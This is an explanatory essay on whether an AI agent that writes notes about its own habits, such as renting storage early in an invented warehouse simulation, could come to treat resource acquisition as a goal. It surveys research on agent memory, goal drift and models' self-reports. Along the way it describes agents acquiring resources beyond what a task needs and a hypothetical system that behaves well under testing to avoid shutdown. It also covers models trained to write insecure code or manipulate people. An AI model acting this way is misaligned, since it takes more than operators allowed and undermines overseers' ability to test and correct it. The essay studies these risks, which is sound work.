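# When AI agents write down their own habits: can a recorded tendency become a goal?

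## What do agents write about their own conduct, and how do they read it again?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, with software that feeds the result of each step back to it. Agents repair software, handle customers' requests and carry out research tasks that can run for hours. As they work, they write notes, meaning text that they later receive again as input, such as reasoning, progress logs, summaries and lists of lessons. Much of this text is about the task, but some of it is about how the agent itself acts. For AI safety, it matters whether an agent that keeps reading about its own habit could come to treat the habit as a goal. This matters most for a habit of acquiring money, storage, access or other resources, because an agent with such a habit takes more than its task needs.

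Imagine, as an invented example, that an agent manages a simulated warehouse. Its operator has told it to fill customers' orders at the lowest cost, and each run covers six simulated months. The agent orders stock, schedules deliveries and can rent spare storage from a neighbour. In March it rents extra space several weeks before it needs any. Demand then rises and rents rise with it, so the early lease saves money. The agent could write several quite different sentences about what happened.

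### Weights, context windows and episodes

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. They do not change in ordinary use, so the warehouse agent has the same weights after its good March as before it.

Anything else the model takes into account has to be in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to a "working memory", as distinct from the training data. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

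An episode is one continuous run of an agent on a task. When it ends, the software clears the context, and the next episode starts with the same weights and whatever text the software loads. The warehouse agent can use the fact that it rented early in spring during its autumn run only if the software loads some text about the spring.

### The forms of self-written text

The reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working out what to do, before it acts or answers. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how Claude restates the request, tries approaches, drops those that fail and checks intermediate results. If the model calls a tool while reasoning, the developer's software must return the trace unchanged with the tool's result so that the model can continue. With older Claude models, the service removes the trace once the user sends a new message. From Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards,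 it keeps the traces of all earlier turns in the context window by default, so an agent late in a long episode can still read its early reasoning.

The people who run the agent see less of its reasoning than the agent does. Anthropic never shows developers the raw trace. They get at most a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they get no reasoning text unless they ask for it. The full trace travels back and forth in encrypted form. If the warehouse agent reasons in March that it likes to keep spare space, that sentence could be part of its input in May without its operator ever having read it.

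A scratchpad is any running text in which an agent keeps track of unfinished work. Some recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls, on what they just found and what they will do next. These are meant for the person watching, but when the software passes them back to the model, it receives the full text, while the person has seen only a summary. For work that spans several sessions, Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends files instead. The agent sets up a progress log and a checklist in the first session, reads them at the start of each later one, and updates the log before a session ends with what it completed and what remains. A scratchpad in a file stays until someone, or the agent, deletes it, while one kept only in the context window disappears when the episode ends.

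When an episode outgrows the context window, the model writes a summary and the software replaces the older turns with it. Developers call this compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer can request the summary at a chosen moment or set a token count that triggers it, replace the default summarizing prompt, and keep the most recent turns word for word. The agent then has only its own summary of the replaced turns, and if the conversation grows long again, the next summary will be partly a summary of the last one.

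What a compaction summary contains depends on the prompt. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, compacts by default when the context window is 90% full. Its default prompt, described in UK AISI's *Compaction*, asks for the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The prompt does not ask about the agent's habits, but an agent could include them under "important discoveries". OpenAI's compaction instead produces an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward and is not meant for human readers, so a developer cannot inspect it to find out whether it mentions a habit.

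Persistent memory is a store of notes that outlasts the episode. With the memory tool, Claude can create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory on the developer's own storage. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for the model to view this directory before doing anything else, to record "status / progress / thoughts" as it works, and to assume that its context, along with any progress it hasn't recorded, might be lost at any moment. The directory can hold both short-term notes for the current task and lessons for every later one.

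Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two stores in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People write "instructions and rules" in one set of files, and Claude writes "learnings and patterns" in an "auto memory", which is on by default. Claude saves what it decides would be useful in a future conversation. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory's index file, whichever is less. Longer topic files are loaded only when Claude opens them. Anthropic lists build commands, debugging insights and "workflow habits" among the things Claude saves, and the last of these could mean the user's habits as well as the agent's. Docker's *Memory Tool* also keeps information between sessions, in a searchable database where agents can store facts, user preferences, project context and "past decisions".

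### The write-and-read loop

The arrangement is easier to reason about in symbols. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, split each step of an agent into thinking and acting:

$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights and $h_t$ for its history at step $t$. The history contains everything the agent has observed, including the present input, and its earlier reasoning and actions. The agent first produces reasoning $z_t$ and then an action $a_t$ that depends on both $h_t$ and $z_t$. At the next step $z_t$ is part of the history, so the agent's own words affect its later actions even within a single episode.

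Liu and colleagues let a memory state $m$ stand in for the history. To follow an agent across episodes it helps to keep the two apart, and to reserve $m$ for notes that survive. Leaving the reasoning implicit, for episode number $k$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} \sim W(\cdot \mid H_k, m_k)$$

The action depends on the history so far and on the notes $m_k$ that the agent had at the start. When the episode ends, a writing step $W$ uses the full history $H_k$ and the old notes to produce new notes. This is slightly simplified, since agents with a memory tool also write during the episode. The weights $\theta$ have no index because they are the same in every episode. Compaction is a similar process within an episode, in which a summary replaces part of $h_t$ and the episode continues.

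Because the agent's weights are fixed, its notes are the only thing inside it that can carry the influence of the spring into the autumn. But if the simulation carries leases over from one run to the next, the agent also begins the autumn with more space, whatever its notes contain. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the notes therefore has to reset the warehouse as well.

The notes also influence what the agent does, its actions are added to the history, and the writing step uses that history to produce the next version of the notes. An agent that has read "I tend to rent early" may rent early again, which adds another early lease to the history that seems to confirm the sentence. Nothing in the formula makes this happen. The writing step might equally drop or correct the sentence, and experiments are needed to find out which occurs.

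The assumption that weights stay fixed may not hold either, because developers can train a model further on what its agents have done. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate regime, in which successful reasoning patterns are consolidated into the weights. An agent no longer needs a note to keep a habit that has been trained into the weights.

### Why developers want the notes

Agents go wrong on long tasks without these records. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "behavioral state decay". An agent identifies a requirement early and violates it later, or sees a command fail and then tries a nearly identical one, sometimes while the relevant fact is still in its context window. The paper adds a second model that runs alongside the acting agent. At the first step and then at fixed intervals, this model reads the task, the recent steps and the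 existing memory bank, edits the bank, and either sends the acting agent a short reminder or stays silent. The bank keeps stable facts separate from attempts and their outcomes.

When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service under fixed rules. Opus 4.6 gained about two and a half points on each when it was the acting agent. Selective reminders worked better than showing the agent the whole bank of notes or sending a reminder every time. These results are decent evidence that notes about a task help during that task, but they leave open whether lessons carried from one task to another help.

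Anthropic offers a feature called dreaming, which is meant to carry lessons across tasks and is close to a product version of the writing step $W$. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the developer picks a model, which receives an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. The model merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries, adds new insights and produces a new store, leaving the old one untouched. The developer can also give instructions, such as the sample one to focus on coding-style preferences and "ignore one-off debugging notes". According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming is good at finding recurring mistakes, preferences that a team shares, and "workflows that agents converge on". Such a workflow is a tendency, a regularity in how agents act. The developer wants the software to find tendencies and write them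 down, and can either review the changes or let them take effect automatically.

The figures for such cross-task memory come from customers and are not independent measurements. Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that uses agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that another customer credits cross-session memory with speeding up document verification by 30%. Harvey's agents remembered workarounds for file types and patterns specific to certain tools, and the verification agents remembered common issues in the work. An agent can use these lessons without any opinion about what sort of agent it is.

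The idea is a few years old. Wu and colleagues describe two early systems. Reflexion stored an agent's verbal reflections on earlier attempts, and Voyager stored reusable skills and retrieved them for new tasks. The field has since grown quickly. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025. It describes a common path in which an agent first accumulates records of particular experiences, then distils them through reflection and consolidation into general facts and reusable skills. Developers benefit most from the distilling, since a note about one occasion is of little use on another. But distilling can also turn a record of what an agent did into guidance on what it should do.

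### Record, description, rule and goal

Here are four sentences the warehouse agent might write in its memory file after its spring run.

| Kind | The agent's note | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "Rented extra space in March, it paid off." | Reports an event and its result |
| Description | "I tend to rent early." | Generalizes about the agent's conduct |
| Rule | "Always rent early." | Prescribes an act for future tasks |
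| Goal | "Maximize the space we hold." | Names an end and leaves the means open |

The record is the easiest to check, because the simulation's log shows whether the agent rented space in March and what it paid. "It paid off" involves some judgement, since it compares the lease with what would have happened otherwise, but the claim is only about that lease and doesn't prescribe what to do next time.

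The description covers many occasions. Like the record, it is true or false, but what happened in one March isn't enough to establish it. Someone would have to count how often the agent rented before it needed to over a number of runs. The description doesn't recommend anything either. A person can write "I tend to interrupt" as a confession, and an agent could likewise write that it tends to rent early as a warning to its later self.

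The rule "Always rent early" can be good or bad advice, and the agent can obey it or not, but it cannot be proved false from a log. It is a standing rule because it applies beyond the task that prompted it. The word "always" removes the conditions that made the March lease sensible, which were rising demand and a low price. An agent that follows the rule in an autumn when demand is low pays for empty shelves.

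The rule covers only one kind of act, and the agent has followed it once it signs a lease early. The goal, "Maximize the space we hold", has no stopping point. Renting early serves it, but so would buying the neighbour out, refusing to give up idle space, or ordering surplus stock to justify another lease, none of which the agent did in March. The goal also omits the operator's instruction to keep costs low.

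An agent could write any of the four after the same lease, but the lease is evidence only for the record. To support the description, the agent would need more cases. To support the rule, it would need a reason to think that other seasons will be like this one, and to support the goal, a reason to want space for something other than filling orders. When asked to write a note, an agent can write any of these without that support. It could instead write a sentence about the world, such as "the neighbour's rents rose when demand did", which would have been just as useful in the autumn and doesn't describe a habit.

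Current memory systems do little to separate records, descriptions and rules. Claude Code stores people's rules apart from Claude's learnings, but if a user asks Claude to remember "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs that install JavaScript packages), that rule goes into auto memory with the learnings. Both stores load at the start of a conversation, and Anthropic says Claude treats them as context, not enforced configuration. A developer who needs to block an action regardless of what the model decides has to use a mechanism outside the model. In its next episode, the agent therefore reads records, descriptions and rules together as plain text. Their wording does not determine which of them it will act on, or whether a sentence phrased as a goal will function as one.

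## When does a recorded habit count as a goal?

An agent can pursue a goal that none of its files mention or ignore one that they state, so a definition of "goal" has to refer to the agent's conduct as well as what its files say.

The warehouse agent has a habit of renting early if it usually does so, even if it has no reason to and has written no note about it. It can also keep a rule in its files and break it every spring. An agent with a goal chooses actions because they bring about a result, and changes its actions when they stop working. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes agentic planning similarly, as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world.

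*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines an instrumental goal as one that an agent doesn't directly value but pursues to achieve something else, such as writing an insightful blog post to gain subscribers. Renting early is instrumental if the agent does it to fill orders cheaply. An intrinsic goal is one the agent would pursue even if it served nothing further. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), AI research has studied how instrumental goals emerge and how to limit them, but has largely left open what kind of thing they are. That gap matters for a recorded habit because an agent could rent early out of habit, to follow a rule, or in pursuit of either kind of goal.

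### How a means can become an end

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses the word "intrinsification" for the change of an instrumental goal into an intrinsic one. Its main example is money, which people want for what it buys, though many come to want more of it with nothing particular to spend it on. The overview cites experiments in which receiving money activated the reward system in adult brains much as pleasant tastes and smells do. According to the overview, buying something a person wants produces a reward signal, and having money usually goes along with that signal. The brain associates the two until acquiring money produces the signal without any purchase.

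In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is similar enough to human learning that intrinsification could also happen to AI agents. If a condition often coincides with success, an agent might start to seek it for its own sake, and they suggest that power could be one such condition. They call their discussion of changing goals the most speculative part of the overview and report no experiment in which an AI agent intrinsified anything.

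They also note that goals can drift in this way only if agents keep adapting after training. The warehouse agent's weights stay fixed, so no reward can strengthen an association in them. But a note can lose its purpose much more simply, as when the agent shortens "rent early when rents are about to rise" to "rent early".

Whether that counts as intrinsification depends on the definition. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of intrinsification in simulated stock trading. Their *Technical Report* on goal drift describes an agent that adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective and drifts away from its original one. An agent that kept following the shortened note at its operator's expense might fit this description. It would not fit the stricter definition if it rented only because it took the note to be an instruction, since it would then be renting in order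 to obey.

### Policies as fixed points in a plan

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), the philosopher Michael Bratman imagines someone who enjoys wine at dinner but wants to work afterwards, and who adopts a policy of having one glass. Such a policy is a general intention, or personal rule. Bratman thinks an intention involves more than a strong desire. According to the definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intentions control conduct, and people tend to keep them without reconsidering and reason further about how to carry them out.

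*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives an everyday example of this. Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to the airport. He has also planned to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves a taxi or a bus. He compares these two for speed, convenience and cost, but treats his earlier intentions to fly and to meet his friend as settled.

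"Always rent early" would work as a policy for the warehouse agent if the agent set aside cash in January for a March lease and turned down a delivery contract that required the same cash. An agent with only a habit might sign a lease every March without planning for it. An observer can therefore learn more from how the agent plans for a lease than from the fact that it signs one.

Policies help people because deliberation takes time, and because people have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. But a sensible person doesn't keep to a policy whatever happens. According to Bratman, learning that the planned act is impossible obliges a person to reconsider, while learning of another reason in its favour normally doesn't. Finding that theatre tickets cost more than expected may prompt a second look, usually depending on the person's habits. If reconsidering is obviously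 worthwhile, though, refusing to do so is irrational unless the person has some reason to distrust that judgement.

Bratman also denies that forming an intention creates a new basic reason to act on it. If it did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an irrational decision could create the reason that tipped the balance in its own favour. By the same argument, the warehouse agent gains no new reason to rent early by writing down that it should. The note can remind it of the reasons it had in March, but those may no longer hold.

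Some of this carries over to an agent that reads its own notes. It too has limited room for deliberation, and since its context disappears between episodes, it may need written plans more than a person does. Engineers have built AI planners based on Bratman's theory. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes one design, IRMA, which stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. A filter removes options that conflict with current plans, and an override lets some of them be considered anyway. The override has to take less computation than full deliberation, or there would be no point in having it.

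A language-model agent usually has no such parts, and the same model that follows a note would also have to evaluate it. Only experiments can show how firmly the agent keeps to its notes.

The agent also has less reason than a person to trust its policies. Bratman's presumption in favour of an earlier policy holds only if the person doesn't distrust how they came to adopt it. Someone who limits themselves to one glass usually remembers why. If the warehouse agent has only the note "Always rent early", it cannot tell whether the note is based on twenty leases or one, or whether another agent wrote it. Bratman's defence of willpower also relies on regret, since the diner knows that they will later be glad to have refused the second glass. It's unclear what could replace that knowledge in an agent whose later episodes remember only what the notes contain.

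Bratman allows that machines may call for a different standard. A planner's designer could reasonably build in whatever strategy of reconsideration works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep a plan that is clearly worse in a particular case. But that justification depends on a designer having compared strategies, and no such comparison supports a rule that the agent wrote after one good March.

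Bratman's account of valuing comes closer to the idea of a goal. He thinks that, in the basic case, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding what to do. Suppose the agent's note reads "count extra space as an advantage when comparing plans". An agent that followed it would favour space in decisions about leases, purchases and stock, although the note mentions none of these. The agent would then have something like a value. If it needed no further purpose for counting space as an advantage, it would also have something like an intrinsic goal.

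### Goals held in notes and goals in the weights

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that lived in a simulated town called Smallville. A language model planned each agent's day using a text description of its goals and a stream of memories in plain language. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. The paper argues that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory stream stating that it desires the thing.

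An agent holds a goal in a note if it pursues the goal only while that note is in its input. Such a goal can guide the agent through a whole episode and still disappear when someone deletes the file. If someone copies the file to a second agent with the same weights, that agent will acquire the goal too. An agent holds a goal in its weights if it pursues the goal without any such note, so deleting files doesn't remove it.

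In principle the two are easy to measure. Let $X$ be the amount of space the agent acquires beyond what its orders need, $m^{+}$ its memory with the note and $m^{-}$ the same memory without it. The note's contribution is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta, m^{+}] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta, m^{-}]$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the weights and the experimenter starts both runs from the same warehouse. The amount that remains without the note, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta, m^{-}]$, may come from the weights, but it may also come from the operator's instructions, from other notes or from plain mistakes.

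If the weights never change, clearing all of the agent's notes makes it identical to an agent that has never run a warehouse. Any tendency to acquire more that it still shows must have been there before it ran one. So unless a developer trains the model further, a recorded habit can become at most a goal stored in the agent's notes.

The division isn't exact, because a note affects behavior only if the weights lead the model to act on it. Training could have left the model inclined to acquire things when it reads certain phrases. Deleting the note would then stop the behavior but not remove the inclination, and a similar phrase in another file might trigger the behavior again.

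Whether a goal is intrinsic does not depend on where it is stored. Because of one line in a file, an agent might pursue space for its own sake throughout one episode, then not pursue it at all in the next. Training might also give a model a lasting tendency to acquire resources only as a means to something else.

### Five tests on the warehouse agent

Suppose the agent has completed several spring runs and is about to begin an autumn run in a warehouse that the experimenter has reset. Its memory file contains the rule "Always rent early" and a log of past leases. If it rents early, we need to distinguish four possible explanations. The agent might be continuing the pattern in its log, as language models often do, or obeying the rule as an instruction. It might have worked out that renting early will help it fill orders, or it might want space for its own sake.

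One test is to remove the reason for acquiring, by giving the agent a reliable forecast of flat demand and steady rents so that an early lease saves nothing. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent collected the key in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In a grid with two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key.

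These agents had no recorded habit of collecting keys, and their prompt explained what keys and doors were for, so the results don't show that a habit became a goal. But they suggest a model may pick up useless things even without a note, so the warehouse experiment needs a comparison agent whose memory never contained the rule or the log.

The experimenter can also block the usual means by having the neighbour stop renting out space. An agent that wants space should look for another way to get it, such as buying racks or refusing to give up an idle bay. Bratman makes the same point about intentions, noting that someone who means to hit a target normally changes their plan for hitting it when they learn where it is. If the agent does nothing, it may have failed to see an alternative. Arghal and colleagues warn that limited ability can look like the absence of a goal, so the experimenter should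 first check that the agent can find other space when its operator asks for it.

An experimenter can measure how much the space matters to the agent by setting up the task so that acquiring space reduces task success. Suppose the lease uses cash that the agent needs for deliveries. The experimenter can raise the rent in steps and record how many late orders the agent accepts for each extra unit of space. An agent that wants space only to fill orders should not accept any late orders to get more of it.

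The experimenter can then delete the rule, or keep it under a heading that attributes it to an agent at another warehouse. Deleting the rule shows how much of the agent's behavior depends on it. Changing the heading shows whether the agent follows the rule because it takes the rule to be about itself. If the new heading makes no difference, the agent is probably treating the rule as general advice.

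The last test measures how broad a goal is by offering the agent a new kind of resource, such as computing time that no order requires. Turning down the offer doesn't rule out an intrinsic goal, because an agent could want storage space for its own sake and not want computing time. How a narrow goal might become broader is a separate problem, which researchers discuss as value systematization.

| Change | Continuing a pattern | Obeying an instruction | Instrumental reasoning | Intrinsic goal of holding space |
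|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early renting saves nothing | Rents early | Rents early | Stops | Rents early |
| Neighbour lets no space | Tries again or stops | Tries again or stops | Looks elsewhere only if orders need space | Looks elsewhere in any case |
| Lease causes late orders | Rents regardless of cost | Depends on whether the rule or the operator's brief prevails | Stops | Accepts some late orders |
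| Rule deleted, log kept | Rents early | Stops | Rents if it pays | Stops if the rule held the goal; continues if the weights do |
| Rule attributed to another agent | Rents early | Rents less, unless it accepts the other agent's authority | Rents if it pays | May weaken if the rule held the goal; continues if the weights do |
| Useless new resource on offer | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it only if the goal extends beyond space |

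If the agent keeps renting after its reason for doing so is removed, that doesn't establish an intrinsic goal, because three of the four explanations predict the same behavior. An agent that reasons instrumentally might also keep renting as insurance if it doubts the forecast. The experimenter can reduce that problem by running the test in the final month, with a lease that ends when the simulation does.

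Instrumental reasoning and an intrinsic goal predict the same lease whenever space is useful, so an observer can barely distinguish them from a profitable season. They predict different behavior when space is useless or expensive. Pattern continuation and obedience are also hard to distinguish, since both predict early renting without a reason and neither leads the agent to look for other kinds of space. An observer can separate these two by deleting either the rule or the log and keeping the other.

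Obedience and an intrinsic goal held in a note are the hardest pair to tell apart. If the note had read "Maximize the space we hold", an agent that was only obeying it would also look for other space when the neighbour had none, and might accept late orders to get it. To test for this, the experimenter could leave the note in place and have the operator tell the agent to disregard it. An agent that was only obeying should then stop. If the agent understood the message and carried on anyway, its attachment to space wouldn't depend on anyone's authority.

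### Is a goal anything more than a good prediction?

Some philosophers would say that these tests leave nothing further to discover. On this view, if "it wants space" predicts and explains the agent's behaviour better than the alternatives, then it wants space. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes this view, called interpretationism. Roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational, a condition that people meet and apples don't.

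Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that any system that people can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett also requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would, which rules out a thermometer. The party planner in Smallville is a good candidate because little connects its many conversations except the goal of a party. Researchers who measure agents often take a similar approach. Arike and colleagues, for example, appeal to Dennett and make no claim about what goes on inside their agents.

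There is also a practical case for this view, because an operator whose agent keeps filling the neighbourhood with empty storage has the same problem whatever is going on inside the model.

The objection is that two systems can match on every prediction anyone has checked and still have different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes two hypothetical AI systems. One does its task as its designers intended, while the other has an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. They behave identically throughout training and differ only when the second has a chance to act on its own goal. A warehouse agent that recognized the tests might likewise refuse the useless lease to keep its access to the warehouse.

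An interpretationist can answer that the two systems would behave differently in circumstances nobody has tried yet. That seems right, and it keeps the view defensible as an account of what a goal is. But then success on the cases already observed is only evidence about the agent's goal, and that evidence is weaker if the cases are few or the agent can tell it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that an observer who can redesign the environment could in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is an optimal planner that generalizes perfectly, which they think is unlikely to hold for language models.

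They therefore also trained probes, small programs that try to read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal square, and some of the agent's planned moves. Probing might help with the warehouse agent too, but even an agent that rents only to fill orders has to keep track of how much space it holds. Finding that quantity inside the model therefore wouldn't show that the agent wants the space for its own sake.

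## Can agents describe their own tendencies correctly?

The warehouse agent could come to write "I tend to rent early" in two ways. It could count the early leases in its lease log, as any other reader of the log could. Or training could have given it a tendency to rent early, which it could report even though nothing in its context shows it. Only in the second case would the agent know something that an outsider with the same files doesn't.

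An operator can check a description taken from a log by recounting the log entries. To check a model's report about its own weights, an experimenter has to watch how the model acts. The experimenter also has to keep the model's past choices out of its context when asking for the report, because otherwise the model might be reading its log.

### Tendencies that training puts in the weights

Researchers create such tendencies by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that showed a trait but never described it. Wang, Engels and colleagues describe the risk experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). A model learned to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in various invented scenarios where neither option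 was labelled. The researchers then asked the model about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sample question, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", and the answer, "Risk-seeking".

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a target word.

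Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the models can't have copied these answers from their training examples, which contained only behavior. Either the model has some access to its own tendency, or the training that made it choose risky options also taught it, as a side effect, to call itself risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models to find out how small a change is enough. They left the original weights $W$ alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In its smallest form, called rank 1, the adapter changes one layer's output for an input $x$ to

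$$h = Wx + \alpha\, b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

where training sets the lists of numbers $a$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Since $a^{\top}x$ is a single number, the adapter can only add more or less of the one direction $b$. If that number hardly varies, the adapter does almost the same thing as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity. So they trained steering vectors as well. The table gives the share of answers that they classed as self-aware.

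| Trained behavior | Large adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, best single layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for untrained models, so it is hard to say how much of each figure is due to the training. The closest thing to a baseline is their test of vectors in the wrong domain. Vectors from the risk experiment produced self-aware answers about code only 18 to 22% of the time, and vectors from the code experiment did so for risk about 10% of the time. When the researchers removed the code directions from the risk vectors, at least 92% of answers about risk were still self-aware. The models therefore seem to have learned to report each trait separately, without gaining a general ability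 to describe themselves. This means an agent that describes its appetite for risk correctly could still be wrong about how much storage it takes.

We would also expect a single vector if the side-effect explanation were true. One of the test questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in one word. A vector that pushes a model towards the concept of risk could make it both choose risky lotteries and answer "risk", without the model examining itself. Wang and colleagues similarly propose, for their own version of the risk experiment, that the model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks. In a model they trained to be safe, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and several words for lowering or reducing.

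The models were less successful at describing a conditional tendency. When trained to take risks only if a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, they learned to do this almost perfectly but could not report it. Renting early only when rents are about to rise is also a conditional habit, so an agent might act on it correctly but describe it wrongly.

Plunkett and colleagues tried tendencies that no single word could describe. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option $o$ had the higher total

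$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\, o_i$$

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate contexts how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

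This result is harder to explain by a single concept the models already had, because each character had five unrelated weights. But the models were answering as Macbeth, so the result may be better evidence about a character they had learned to play than about the models themselves.

Models can also report a tendency fairly accurately after acquiring it, then underreport it after retraining reduces it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in general, and then retrained them on correct examples. Across 15 models, measured and self-rated harmfulness correlated at 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves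 at 0.62. After retraining, they still averaged 0.43 but rated themselves at 0.14, mostly because the two smaller models stayed harmful. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Still, a developer who retrained the warehouse agent to rent less would have reason to check its leases before believing a note that it had stopped.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

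Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions of its own behavior with another model's predictions of it. They trained the first model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer would be an even number or the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If both models relied only on those facts, the first should have had no consistent advantage in predicting its own behavior on new tasks.

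Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behavior 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35%. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by further training, without asking it about the change, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

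The advantage was limited to short answers. The models did no better than guessing the most common result when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review or the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally working out its next few words, which would not work for a whole review or for six months of running a warehouse. The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user, which is closer to a habit than the second letter of an answer is. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change an answer under pressure 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

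Other introspection experiments, such as those in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), test whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. The inserted concept is a temporary state rather than a tendency.

### When self-reports and behavior come apart

Results from psychologists' questionnaires are much less encouraging. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. The models also did tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk task, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some cards carried penalties. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research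 on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

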